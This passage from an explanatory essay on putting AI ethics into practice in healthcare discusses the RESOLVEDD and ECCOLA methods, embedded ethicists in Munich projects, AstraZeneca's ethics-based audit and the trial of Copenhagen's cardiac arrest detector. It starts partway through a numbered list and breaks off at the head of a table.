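8. Decide on one and give the reasons.
9. Defend the decision against the best objections to it.

If the team wrote down its answers, it would have a record of the reasons for its decision and the alternatives it rejected, which a code history tends to leave out.

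Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, tried RESOLVEDD with five teams of four or five bachelor's students at the University of Jyväskylä. During a ten-week course, each team designed a futuristic product and built a prototype. The course required the teams to use RESOLVEDD and gave them two lectures on it, written instructions and regular sessions with the teachers. At the end, they presented a poster showing the ethical issues they had found and how they had dealt with them. The researchers then interviewed each team as a group.

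All five teams criticized having to use an ethics tool. One called it "a burden" that its members remembered only after they had designed something. That team said it got much more out of ordinary conversations about ethics, and then forced the results into the nine steps to meet the requirement.

Vakkuri and Kemell report that the procedure nevertheless produced documents recording the teams' decisions, the reasons for them and the ideas the teams had discarded. At least one ethical discussion also affected a design. A team worried about misuse of its product, a kind of vehicle, decided to register it biometrically so that only its owner could use it.

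But RESOLVEDD did not make the teams accountable. The vehicle team had not studied who would be liable if a thief killed somebody with the vehicle. Like the Finnish healthcare developers, teams argued that they were not accountable because their products were only concepts and prototypes.

The trial does not establish Vakkuri and Kemell's conclusion that the mere presence of an ethical tool made the students more responsible, because every team used the tool and the researchers did not measure anyone's sense of responsibility beforehand. Students whose teachers regularly asked them to discuss ethics might have responded the same way without the nine steps. Vakkuri and Kemell leave open whether another method would have worked as well.

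The finding about lasting use is more convincing, even though the researchers did not follow the students into later projects. None of the teams wanted to keep using RESOLVEDD after the course, and they said so to researchers at the university that had taught them, even though a kinder answer would have been more polite. Vakkuri and Kemell infer that this kind of commitment ends when the outside pressure does.

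This may matter less for a company than it seems, because an employer or a regulator can keep a requirement in force for as long as a product is on sale, whereas a course ends after ten weeks. Vakkuri and Kemell point out that managers often imposed agile methods, now standard in software development, regardless of what developers thought of them. But a requirement cannot guarantee honest use. If a team decides in conversation and fills in the form afterwards, the reasons on the form may be tidier than the ones that led to the decision.

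The Jyväskylä group later produced ECCOLA, a deck of 21 cards designed to fit into agile work. Each card contains an explanation of why an issue matters, suggestions for what to do about it and an example. Agile teams divide a project into sprints, periods of a few weeks with a fixed list of tasks. At the start of a sprint, the team picks the cards that are relevant to its tasks. It keeps them at hand while it works, and at the end it checks whether it did what it had planned.

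One card covers documenting trade-offs. The team building the kidney injury score could pick it for the sprint in which it sets the alert threshold. The card would prompt the team to ask which aims conflict, who should choose between them and where to record the reasons. The team might then add a task to compare missed injuries and false alarms at thresholds of 10%, 15% and 20%, have a ward doctor choose a threshold, and file a dated half-page note with the doctor's name. At the end of the sprint, somebody would check that the note exists, so that a new employee who asks about the threshold two years later can get an answer.

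This follows the advice in Vakkuri and colleagues' survey article to put ethical requirements on the same task list as everything else. Cards should interrupt work less than a separate nine-step exercise, but they still have the weakness that the student trial exposed. The team chooses its own cards, so a team that has never thought about how its speech recogniser handles regional accents may not pick a card that would raise the subject.

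### What an embedded ethicist does

RESOLVEDD and ECCOLA leave the ethical thinking to developers, whereas embedded ethics adds a trained ethicist to the team. In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) argue that ethicists should work with developers from the planning stage onward and meet them regularly. They think it is not enough for developers to call an ethicist when they notice a problem, because they may miss some problems. One developer in the US focus groups, for example, had too little training in ethics to "even know what the problems are".

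Ideally, the ethicist would be a full member of the team or, failing that, regularly attend its meetings. McLennan and colleagues give the example of Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist at Harvard's Wyss Institute, who took part in laboratory meetings, helped draft research protocols and wrote papers with the scientists.

The Technical University of Munich has used embedded ethics in seven health AI projects since 2019. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox of nine methods drawn from these projects. An ethicist who joins a project begins with two of them, reviewing the ethics literature on its subject and analysing who has a stake in it. The ethicist also agrees with the team on what the job includes, since engineers often expect an ethicist to rule on whether their research is ethical.

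Once development is under way, the ethicist ordinarily spends part of each week attending the team's regular meetings, talking with individual colleagues and, where possible, working in the same rooms. The rest of the week is for research. The ethicist may observe how engineers make decisions, interview them about their work, interview patients and others outside the team, or run focus groups. The ethicist also does bias analysis, checking with the developers whether the training data represent the patients who will use the product and whether the data leave out anything important. The ethicist then presents the findings at a team meeting or a workshop, which can last from two hours to a whole day. Finally, the ethicist, engineers and doctors publish the results together, including the product's limits.

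Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time ethics post for the whole of a project. This would add a fourth salary to a three-person team like the one behind the Finnish memory test. Willem and colleagues admit that many projects cannot afford such a post, and advise them to embed someone for selected phases only.

The ethicist may not have any power. McLennan and colleagues say the team should decide at the start who makes decisions and how it will handle disagreements. One option is to follow the model of hospital ethics consultation and leave the final decision with the lead developer. They also want teams to report which ethical issues they found, how they reasoned, where they disagreed and what they left unresolved, as far as commercial secrecy allows. Such a report would give outsiders a view of the development process that a model card does not.

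### Thirteen challenges in a cancer project

One large-scale example is the 4D PICTURE project, a European collaboration developing tools to help people with breast cancer, prostate cancer or melanoma choose between treatments. Some of its models predict how an individual patient would fare under each treatment. Another tool draws on what people with cancer have written online and is meant to help patients talk with their doctors. A diagram called the MetroMap shows the course of care as a metro network, with treatments as lines.

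*Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025), by Bak, Hartman and colleagues, describes how two ethicists began by studying the plans for each part of the project and searching for literature on the ethical questions these raised. They circulated a summary that researchers without a background in ethics could follow, and revised it after conversations with the people doing the work. In 2023 they presented the results to the whole consortium to check that they had not missed anything important and to get the researchers thinking about ethics in their own work. The process produced a list of 13 challenges.

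Several of them turn a broad principle into a question that a developer has to answer, such as whether a model should use a patient's postcode. Bak and colleagues consider a model that predicts quality of life after treatment for a stroke. People in poorer neighbourhoods have a lower quality of life after a stroke on average, so the postcode may make the predictions more accurate. If a health service uses the model to direct extra resources to those neighbourhoods, including the postcode may be justified. If it uses the model to decide whose treatment is worth the cost, including the postcode would penalise people for their housing and other circumstances beyond their control. The developer therefore has to know what the model is for, as well as whether the postcode improves its accuracy.

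The layout of the MetroMap raises a similar problem. Some prostate cancers grow so slowly that monitoring them is a good alternative to treatment, which often causes complications. If the map shows monitoring as one line beside several treatments, patients may give it less weight, because people tend to divide their attention equally among options. The designers could instead show the choice between monitoring and treatment first, then the choice of treatments. Bak and colleagues think that designers should usually influence patients as little as possible, but that some deliberate steering can be justified.

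The paper raises these questions but does not report how the modellers and designers answered them. It does report changes in how the consortium works. For example, the consortium's plan did not cover environmental sustainability until the ethicists held a session on the subject and asked every part of the project to explain how it would address it. The tools were still in development when the paper appeared, so their design could still change.

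### Design changes that followed

The clearest changes were in a smaller project in Munich. PhysioMio is a wearable sensor that measures muscle activity so people recovering from a stroke can train at home. For *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation*, Bechtel, Buyx and Zimmermann (2026) interviewed 13 patients and seven physical therapists between October 2023 and January 2026. They took the findings to regular meetings with the developers, and towards the end interviewed them about what had changed.

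The developers had planned to show patients how their progress compared with other patients' progress. Some patients liked the idea, but others thought it unfair because people start from different points and recover at different rates. The team decided to compare each patient only with their own starting point.

The developers had also imagined people wearing the sensor all day, because to them "all data is relevant". Patients and therapists feared having too much data to deal with, and several did not want the device to intrude on their private lives. The team decided to record in detail only during training exercises and to summarise the data from everyday movement, which limits what a therapist can see of a patient's day.

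Bechtel and colleagues describe the original plan, the objection and the new decision, which is more than most accounts of ethics in AI development offer. But the evidence comes from the ethics team's own interview with the developers, and the paper includes no dated design documents that would let an outsider check the sequence. The patients had seen only pictures of an early sensor, so nobody yet knows whether the new display motivates them better. The changes concern feedback and data collection, and offer little guidance on handling a model's errors or biases.

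It is also unclear how much the changes depended on expertise in ethics. A good user researcher who asked patients about wearing a sensor all day would probably have heard the same complaints. The ethicists may have noticed sooner that monitoring could turn a therapist from a helper into a supervisor, but the study had no comparison team to test this.

Other projects left more modest results. The table gives the examples that Willem and colleagues describe in most detail.

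| Project | What the embedded researchers did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| METHAD, software that advises on moral dilemmas in hospitals | Looked for relevant factors missing from the data | The team added factors to the dataset and the user interface; quality of life after treatment is the example given |
| DR-AI, diagnostic tools for skin disease and radiology | Held workshops based on model cards and data sheets | A joint paper gained a limitations section informed by the workshops, with a model card in its appendix |
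| MedAIcine, AI for medical imaging | Tested how well models for chest X-rays worked by sex, race and age, and by combinations of these | The tests showed that older women were at a particular disadvantage |
| NEUROTECH, brain implants and related technology | Observed relations between researchers and patients | The researchers identified a need for plans covering the end of a clinical trial |
| Geriatronics, robots for older people's care | Ran focus groups with nursing students and workshops with nurses and engineers | The students suggested uses the engineers had not thought of, and a workshop produced a shared framework for the research |

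Only the METHAD entry describes a change to the software itself. That project had an ethicist among its four core members and was building a tool for ethical decisions, so it is weak evidence of what an ethicist could achieve on an ordinary diagnostic product. The DR-AI model card improved disclosure by letting other developers see how the model performs across groups. The X-ray tests gave developers a finding they could act on, but Willem and colleagues do not report that anyone changed the models in response.

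Nearly all of this evidence also comes from one circle of researchers. Alena Buyx, a professor at the Munich university, co-wrote the 2022 proposal, the toolbox paper and the papers on 4D PICTURE and PhysioMio. Her colleagues know the projects better than anyone else, but they have a reason to notice the successes of an approach they helped create.

### Whether an insider can still question the project

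Ethicists have long disagreed about whether they should join research projects or criticise them from a distance. An ethicist who works alongside the team and co-authors its papers may come to accept the project's purpose and suggest only improvements. For the kidney injury score, an embedded ethicist might secure a better threshold and a fairer dataset without asking whether the ward needs more nurses instead of another alert. A funder has usually approved the aim before the ethicist arrives, and the ethicist's salary may depend on the project going ahead.

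Bak and colleagues warn that embedded ethicists may neglect larger issues, such as the growing influence of big technology companies on healthcare, and that their presence can give a project undeserved respectability. They still think ethicists are more useful inside projects at present, because organisations already have plenty of general principles. The difficulty lies in applying them and making trade-offs, which requires close knowledge of a project. They also say the whole team must share responsibility for ethical judgements. Vakkuri and colleagues likewise advise companies against appointing one person to implement ethics.

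McLennan and colleagues respond to the same worry by saying that ethicists should not assume technology is the best answer to a social need. They recognise that an ethicist may face people with far more power, and mention the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. They suggest that certification or binding regulation may sometimes be necessary to stop companies from using embedded ethics to look good.

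This is a good reason to have an ethicist inside the project, but it does not show that the ethicist will question whether the project should exist. Bak and colleagues concede that working within 4D PICTURE limited their discussion of biased data to Europe, although the shortage of health data in poorer countries is a huge concern. In the PhysioMio study, one patient complained of getting physical therapy perhaps once a week. More hours with a therapist would also have addressed that complaint, but the study examined how a device would affect care and did not compare it with hiring more staff.

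An outsider could ask that kind of question before the money is committed, while an embedded ethicist works on the details afterwards. Bak and colleagues propose a more limited outside role for future projects, with an external ethicist checking the insiders' list of ethical challenges. The external ethicist would also need access to the team's documents and staff to judge what it then did about those challenges.

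## AstraZeneca's audit against its own AI principles

In the last quarter of 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside firm to compare its handling of AI with principles it had published a year earlier, and gave the firm access to documents and staff. Mökander and Floridi, of the Oxford Internet Institute, followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months and describe them in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022).

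AstraZeneca, based in Cambridge, England, had more than 76,000 employees at the time. Its main business is medicines, not clinical software, and it uses AI to look for promising drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by severity. Patients rarely deal with these systems directly, but they could be harmed if one rated a dangerous reaction as minor.

The researchers joined weekly meetings, read working documents and sat in while the auditors questioned staff. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once. They made no recordings, so the quotations in their article come from notes. Unlike the researchers who interviewed the Finnish prototype teams, they could compare what people told them with what they had heard in meetings.

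An ethics-based audit can examine an organisation's procedures, one of its units or a piece of software. Outside experts examined a single deployed system, Copenhagen's cardiac arrest detector for emergency calls, whereas AstraZeneca's auditors looked at procedures and the people who were supposed to follow them. A company's own auditors usually get better access than outsiders but may overlook flaws in work they believe in. AstraZeneca tried to get the benefits of both by having its internal audit department coordinate the work and the outside firm carry it out.

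### Five principles and four instruments

AstraZeneca took more than six months to agree on its principles, consulting employees, senior managers and outside experts. Its board published them in November 2020. They require the company's use of data and AI to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. The company then spent about another year introducing them. Each business area could set its own rules and procedures for AI, as long as these were consistent with the principles, and four company-wide instruments supported the local work.

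The first was a compliance document, which turned each principle into more specific commitments. Under "accountable", for example, the company promised to oversee each system in proportion to its impact and risk, and to use testing and procedures to anticipate harmful consequences.

The Responsible AI Playbook gave more detailed guidance on developing, testing and deploying AI. It is an online collection of resources and good practices, with summaries of the regulations that apply to different uses. The research and development (R&D) data office wrote it, and everyone in the company can read it.

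AstraZeneca also created an AI resolution board to review high-risk uses, and an internal consultancy to advise projects, teach staff about risks and monitor how teams governed their work. Mökander and Floridi do not describe any case that went to the board, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped or changed a project.

The audit was the fourth instrument, and the only one that involved an independent party.

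### Deciding which systems the principles cover

Before employees could apply the principles, they had to know which systems the principles covered. The internal audit department feared that a narrow definition of AI would leave risky systems unexamined, while some managers and statisticians in IT and R&D worried that a broad one would add paperwork to well-established methods. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, explaining that the team used only standard statistical techniques, though on a large scale.

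Both sides had a point. A statistician could fairly describe a kidney injury score that adds up eight weighted measurements as ordinary arithmetic, but a badly chosen weight could leave a patient without treatment.

In *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) report that the company spent "countless meetings" on the question. They describe a trade-off between making a definition precise, easy to apply and general. For example, a rule that covered only neural networks would be fairly precise and easy to apply, but it would miss the kidney score. A rule that covered any software that might affect a patient would include the score, but employees could disagree about what "might affect" means.

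According to Mökander and Floridi, AstraZeneca ended the argument over how to define AI by keeping a high-level definition that each business area could refine. The Playbook then listed the capabilities that bring a system under the principles, such as emulating cognitive tasks, and gave examples of what is and isn't covered. One example is the t-test, a standard way to check whether two groups' averages differ by more than chance would readily produce. The principles do not apply when a researcher runs a t-test while analysing data, but they do apply to an automated statistical test that informs decisions about people, such as dividing patients between the arms of a clinical trial.

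The mathematics may be the same in both cases, so the Playbook's examples focus on what depends on the result. By that reasoning, the kidney score would be covered, whatever the statistician called it.

The *AI Ethics Principles* of the Swiss drug company Roche instead use the OECD's general definition, which defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition can cover new kinds of systems that a list would miss. But it would probably not have ended the dispute at AstraZeneca, because the manager who said they did "not do AI" could have argued about what counts as inferring.

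Examples are much less useful for finding every AI system in a large company than for helping an employee who already has a particular project in mind. AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business areas to identify and select projects for the audit.

Relying on managers to nominate projects is a serious weakness in the audit. Managers have good reason to choose projects with tidy records, and those who believe their team does no AI work may not nominate any. The selected projects may have been typical, but the auditors couldn't check this without an inventory of AI projects.

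### Low, medium and high risk

AstraZeneca sorted the systems its principles covered into three risk classes, based on the kinds of risk each system posed to people and to the company, and on how far it made decisions without human judgement. Higher-risk systems needed more oversight. A tool that helps chemists search old papers would presumably be low-risk, while software that assigns trial patients to treatments by itself would need much closer attention.

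The business areas did not agree on what a risk was, however. The many R&D staff who work with patients or their data tended to think of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks. For example, a sales team might buy software that predicts which doctors are likely to prescribe a new drug, and consider it low-risk because the contract is sound. A researcher might worry that the software will steer the drug towards patients who do not need it. Mökander and Floridi do not report how many systems fell into each risk class.

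The researchers' advice on standardizing audits across the company changed during 2022. In May, Mökander and Floridi recommended uniform checks of legal compliance, with open-ended questions about risk adapted to each business area. In November, Mökander and colleagues wrote that uniform compliance checks were not always feasible because laws differ between countries and sectors. They instead recommended a common risk audit for every area, in which managers could justify their local choices. Neither recommendation covers what an auditor should do when a manager's justification is poor.

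### From "fair" to a question about datasets

In the compliance document, the principle "fair" became two commitments. AstraZeneca would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and would treat people and communities fairly in the design, process and outcomes of its AI systems. To meet the first, a project team has to consider whom its data represent and be able to account for its choice. The auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their datasets.

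This did put part of the principle into practice, because a team that expects such a question has a reason to keep a record of the answer. But the commitment does not specify what would be good enough. "Inclusive" could mean that a dataset contains some women, that it contains as many women as men, or that a model trained on it works equally well for both. The kidney injury model whose training patients were only 6.38% women would meet the first definition but not the other two. The word "endeavour" also allows a team to comply by trying, even if it does not succeed. A stricter commitment could have required every team working with patient data to report the share of women in it and the model's sensitivity for each sex.

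The auditors asked what evidence could show that a system was fair. According to Mökander and Floridi, the most fruitful moments came when the company's experts and the auditors discussed how to measure properties such as fairness. They think measures in this kind of audit should mainly prompt ethical discussion and inform design, not decide whether a system is ethical. They note that researchers have proposed more than 20 measures of fairness, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target.

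A list of yes-or-no questions can become a box-ticking exercise. One of the auditors said the most useful information came from listening to answers and following them up. But unless the auditor and the team agree in advance on what would count as unfair, it is hard to see how any project could fail an audit.

The auditors could not get answers about the data behind software from outside suppliers. When they asked about one system's training data, an employee replied, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." The employee had tried and failed to get it, and told the auditors to ask the external partner. The Finnish team that built a memory test on someone else's speech recogniser had a similar problem, although AstraZeneca's size gives it far more power to make demands of a supplier.

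Mökander and Floridi recommend that companies add ethical criteria to their existing purchasing procedures. They warn that managers may otherwise move sensitive projects to outside partners to escape the internal rules.

### What the auditors examined

The audit had two parts. In the governance audit, the auditors assessed whether the company's structures and procedures were sound and complete. For the in-depth audits, they looked at selected projects that developed or used AI. They interviewed the main decision-makers, read samples of documentation, and asked managers and developers how and why they had built particular systems.

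The auditors did not review source code, datasets or model outputs in detail, and they did not technically test any individual AI system. This surprised some employees. One complained that the discussion covered only basic assumptions and the completeness of the documentation, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Mökander and Floridi defend the procedure by arguing that people can understand a technology through its design and intended purpose, even if its inner workings are obscure. An audit of procedures also requires less access to confidential data and can improve systems the company has not yet built. They concede that such an audit cannot verify what effects self-learning systems will have over time.

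That concession is too narrow, because an audit of procedures cannot verify how well a fixed model works either. A kidney score could miss most injuries in women even if its developers had documented it completely, assigned it the correct risk class and followed procedures closely. The auditors could usefully ask whether the team had tested the score separately on men and women, but they would have to take the team's word for the result.

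An audit of this kind could do more to make development transparent, because the auditors asked why teams had built systems as they did. But Mökander and Floridi do not report how often the auditors found an explanation written at the time of the decision.

According to Mökander and colleagues, AstraZeneca took transparency to mean that every business area must be open about its use of AI and about its systems' strengths and limitations, which is mostly a commitment to disclosure. The compliance document also called for clear assumptions and appropriate documentation of algorithms, but a team could describe an algorithm well without recording who chose it or what the alternatives were.

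### What the audit cost and what it changed

The audit took 14 weeks. Mökander and colleagues estimate that AstraZeneca's employees spent around 2,000 hours on it, roughly one person's working year. The company also paid the auditor a fee, which they do not give. About four full-time staff had also worked on introducing AI governance across the company during 2020 and 2021, so the audit was a small part of the total effort. Mökander and Floridi call the audit "relatively light-touch". Technical tests would have added to the cost.

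They argue that companies have a financial incentive to pay for audits because problems are cheaper to fix early. They cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix in testing as in design. But the estimate covers software bugs in general, and they did not measure any savings at AstraZeneca.

The prospect of an audit had the clearest effects. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because they knew auditors were coming, and business areas developed procedures to show they were following the principles. One employee worried that the preparations were taking over, and felt the need to remind the team that the purpose was "to do the right thing". Another said that working with the company's AI ethics and governance team had raised new points to consider when developing an AI system. Even during the audit, parts of the company were unaware of the compliance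 document.

Mökander and Floridi do not identify any product that changed as a result of the audit or set out the auditors' recommendations. They chose to study the difficulties of carrying out an audit rather than its effects on AI systems, partly because the ethical risks of a particular system are hard to assess. The audit may well have led to changes, but it was intended for the company's own decision-makers, so patients, doctors and trial participants have no way to find out.

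### How much weight the study can bear

Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on researchers with ties to the company. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and the researchers got their access through that relationship. The university administered and paid out the money. Mökander and Floridi state that their research was academically independent, but acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to produce results the company will like.

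They also signed a non-disclosure agreement with the auditor, which they describe only as a leading professional services firm. Readers cannot check its experience with AI or whether it sold other services to AstraZeneca, which might have made it reluctant to criticise the company.

The November 2022 article requires more caution because three of its five authors were AstraZeneca employees who had helped lead the introduction of AI governance, so they were partly assessing their own work. Its general message is that the challenges are real but manageable.

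Still, the original study reports several problems that a company would rather not advertise, such as the missing inventory, the supplier's inaccessible data and the employees who had not heard of the compliance document. These are its most believable findings, because neither the company nor the researchers who depended on it had a reason to invent them.

The claim that AstraZeneca's efforts are "highly representative" of those of other large firms is weaker. Mökander and Floridi support it by naming other companies that have adopted AI principles, including Google, Microsoft and BMW, but companies with similar principles may apply them very differently. Mökander and colleagues also argue that drug companies are unusually well placed to put AI governance into practice because of their long experience with sensitive data and strict laws. If so, a firm without that experience might find an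 audit harder than AstraZeneca did.

### AI governance at AstraZeneca since the audit

More recently, AstraZeneca has concentrated on making its reviews faster. In CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca's AI Strategy* (2025), chief data officer Brian Dummann describes an "AI Accelerator" that brings together technology, legal, compliance and governance staff to speed up the introduction of new technology and the review of proposed uses. Dummann says processes that once took weeks or months now need to take hours or days.

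The company is also combining its separate assessments for privacy, security and AI governance, so that one form shows where a proposal needs further review. This follows Mökander and Floridi's advice to avoid duplicating existing procedures. AstraZeneca is also leaving more of the first decisions to employees, while experts concentrate on high-risk cases. That makes it more important for employees to recognise a high-risk case, and the business areas differed in how they did this in 2021. Dummann gives no figures for how many proposals the reviewers change or reject, and the interviewer, a marketing director at the data management company Informatica, did not press for them.

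An undated job advertisement on WORK180, *Senior Director, AI Governance*, describes a post in AstraZeneca's R&D organisation. The director oversees AI governance assessments, develops policies on matters such as accountability and bias, and works with the company-wide governance staff. The business school IMD reports that AstraZeneca has also started a training programme across the company, which includes an accreditation in generative AI.

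AstraZeneca warns investors in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that AI can amplify discriminatory decisions, malfunction and produce results that are difficult to explain. It says these risks may grow as it uses more AI in sensitive areas such as clinical trials and medical decision-making. The warning is frank, but listed companies have to disclose their main risks, and AstraZeneca gives investors no count of high-risk systems and no example of a problem that a review has caught.

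Drug regulators have set out more specific expectations for records. The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* calls for detailed, traceable and verifiable documentation of where data came from, how developers processed them and what analytical decisions they made. The employee who could not answer the auditors' question about training data might have been able to with such records, if the supplier had kept them too and was willing to share them.

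## Copenhagen's cardiac arrest detector for emergency calls

Copenhagen's detector analyses calls to 112, the Danish emergency number, and alerts the dispatcher when it detects signs of a possible cardiac arrest. Researchers tested it in a randomised trial, and a group of about 30 people then assessed it against the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI.

A person in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so someone else has to make the emergency call. The dispatcher must identify the arrest over the phone and then talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which keeps blood moving by pressing on the chest. Every minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival by about 10%. Copenhagen's 65 or so dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, were missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests. Only about 1% of calls concern one, and each dispatcher gets just 10 to 20 such calls a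 year.

Den Præhospitale Virksomhed's *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a set of slides from the region's emergency medical service, dates the idea for the detector to a meeting in March 2016. The service had just reviewed 1,300 cardiac arrest calls to learn how the ones its staff failed to recognise differed from the rest. Corti, a Danish company founded two months earlier, had software that searched conversations for patterns. The slides list four questions for a doctoral project on combining this work with the software, the last of which was how the software would affect survival, resuscitation and the use of defibrillators.

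### From a phone call to an alert

The system first turns speech into text with a neural network trained on Danish. A second program, the classifier, uses the words so far to estimate the probability that the patient's heart has stopped, and updates the estimate every second. When the estimate passes a fixed threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen, which the dispatcher can ignore. The system never displays a message that there is no cardiac arrest.

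Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, give an example from the team that commissioned the software. If the caller answers yes when asked whether the patient is unconscious, the estimated likelihood of cardiac arrest rises. If the caller then mentions blue lips, it rises again, and the two together trigger the alert.

An example in the 2017 slides shows why such calls are difficult. A dispatcher asks whether a man is breathing, and his relative is not sure. About 40 seconds later, the relative says he is gasping and that it sounds like snoring, and the alert appears two seconds after that. Such gasping, called agonal breathing, is a strong sign of cardiac arrest, but callers easily mistake it for normal breathing.

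### Choosing which errors to accept

The team favoured sensitivity over specificity (the share of calls without a cardiac arrest that set off no alert) because it considered a missed arrest much more harmful than a false alarm. But false alarms can send an ambulance and a doctor to the wrong person, and prolonged CPR can break the ribs of someone whose heart is beating, although that person would probably fight back. Frequent false alarms also give dispatchers a reason to disregard the next alert.

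Zicari and colleagues could not find a justification for the particular balance the team chose. The kidney score's 20% threshold also lacked one.

The team and Corti's developers also decided to make the model disregard everything except words. An earlier version had used background sound, which made sense because agonal breathing is so informative, but passing buses and chairs dragged across a floor sounded similar and caused many false alarms. They knew the model would now ignore some noises that were good evidence of an arrest.

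The team accepted more false alarms in the first decision and more missed arrests in the second. Discarding background sound also affected fairness, because the alert then depended entirely on the speech recogniser. A gasp sounds much the same whatever language the caller speaks, but a Danish speech recogniser may not understand a caller who speaks English.

The reason for discarding background sound is public because outsiders asked about it. The two clinical papers on the system do not discuss the decision.

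### A test on calls from 2014

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested the system on recordings of a year of emergency calls. They used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to identify the real arrests and excluded cases such as those where the caller had already started CPR, which left 108,607 calls, including 918 cardiac arrests. They trained and tested the model on separate sets of calls from that year.

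| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised, out of 918 | 772 | 665 |
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.4% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| False alarms per arrest recognised | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The false alarm figures are calculated from the positive predictive values. Of every 1,000 alerts from the model, 209 were correct, which is 3.8 false alarms for each correct one. Over the year, the model recognised 107 more arrests than the dispatchers did and raised roughly 1,600 more false alarms, or about 15 for each additional arrest. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Fifteen false alarms add little work if the dispatcher only asks two more questions each time, but much more if each one sends out an ambulance.

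The model missed only ten arrests that a dispatcher had recognised, so it looked promising as a second check on calls. But it gave its results at the end of each recording, which would be too late to help during a real call. The researchers also had to find the dispatchers' false alarms by searching written logs for expressions such as "lifeless", which makes that count less certain. All the calls came from one service in one year, so this was not an external validation. Blomberg and colleagues called for tests elsewhere and for a randomised trial that would measure survival.

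The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) had already reported that the software could spot 95% of cardiac arrests. A buyer relying on that figure would have expected it to miss one arrest in 20, but in the published study it missed nearly one in six.

### The randomised trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether the alerts helped dispatchers on live calls. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, whenever the model suspected a cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. In the control group, the computer recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it. The researchers then used the registry to exclude false alarms. They also excluded calls in which CPR had already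 begun and a few other kinds of calls, which left 654 calls about confirmed arrests.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers began CPR instructions in 65% of calls with an alert and 62% of those without, which was also not a significant difference.

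The model did about as well as before. Across all the calls it processed, it recognised 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, or 4.6 false alarms for each correct alert, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. If the dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest, although this would have raised the total sent by only 2.7%.

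The researchers planned the trial around a difference of ten percentage points, but it could not have shown a benefit that large. It included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so recognising all of them would have added only 9.5 points. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. Dispatchers in the control group had also seen alerts on other calls, and may have learned from them to ask the right questions sooner.

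Some of the problems were practical. The servers were too small, so the model processed only 75% of the calls received during the trial. The lead researcher had introduced the system to dispatchers in one-hour sessions at four staff meetings, and they then had a month to try it. Blomberg and colleagues later wrote that they should have provided more education.

The team did not measure survival because, they told Zicari and colleagues, doing so would have required either several cities or about eight years of calls. That is a fair reason, but the last of the four questions from 2017 went unanswered.

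The emergency service put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, after the trial had finished collecting data at the end of 2019 but before its results were published in January 2021. Zicari and colleagues report that the service's chief executive approved the deployment, but they don't give the reasons. There was a case for deployment because the model had occasionally detected an arrest minutes before the dispatcher did, and the alerts took little time to handle. That case would be easier to judge if the service had published dated reasons for its decision.

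### How Z-Inspection works

Z-Inspection is a method for assessing an AI system against the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had set up. The group derived seven requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Zicari and colleagues consider the requirements too general to apply directly, because they do not specify what "fairness" means for, say, an emergency call, or when during development a team should check it.

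The assessment began with a check for conflicts of interest. The organisers then put together a team of philosophers, lawyers, doctors, social scientists, engineers and patient representatives, and agreed on what the assessment would cover.

The team then wrote usage scenarios in online workshops with the Copenhagen researchers, describing what happens during a call, who takes part and what each of them wants. Callers want instructions they can follow, for instance, and Corti wants satisfied clients. Writing this down made the assessors consider people who never see the software, such as the patient's family, who may want to know after a death whether to hold the dispatcher, the paramedics or the software responsible.

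The experts then described, in their own words, the problems they saw, so that a cardiologist or a philosopher could raise something a checklist would not have covered. This worked so well that Zicari and colleagues feared they would have "discussed interminably".

To end the discussion, they split into four working groups: ethics; law and healthcare; healthcare alone; and machine learning. Each group worked independently and recorded every issue on a short form, choosing the principle, requirement and sub-requirement that fitted it best. They also compared the issues with a published catalogue of common ethical conflicts, such as accuracy against explainability. At a final workshop, they merged the results into ten issues and nine conflicts. The table shows how they classified the ten issues.

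| EU requirement | What it covers | Issues the team assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
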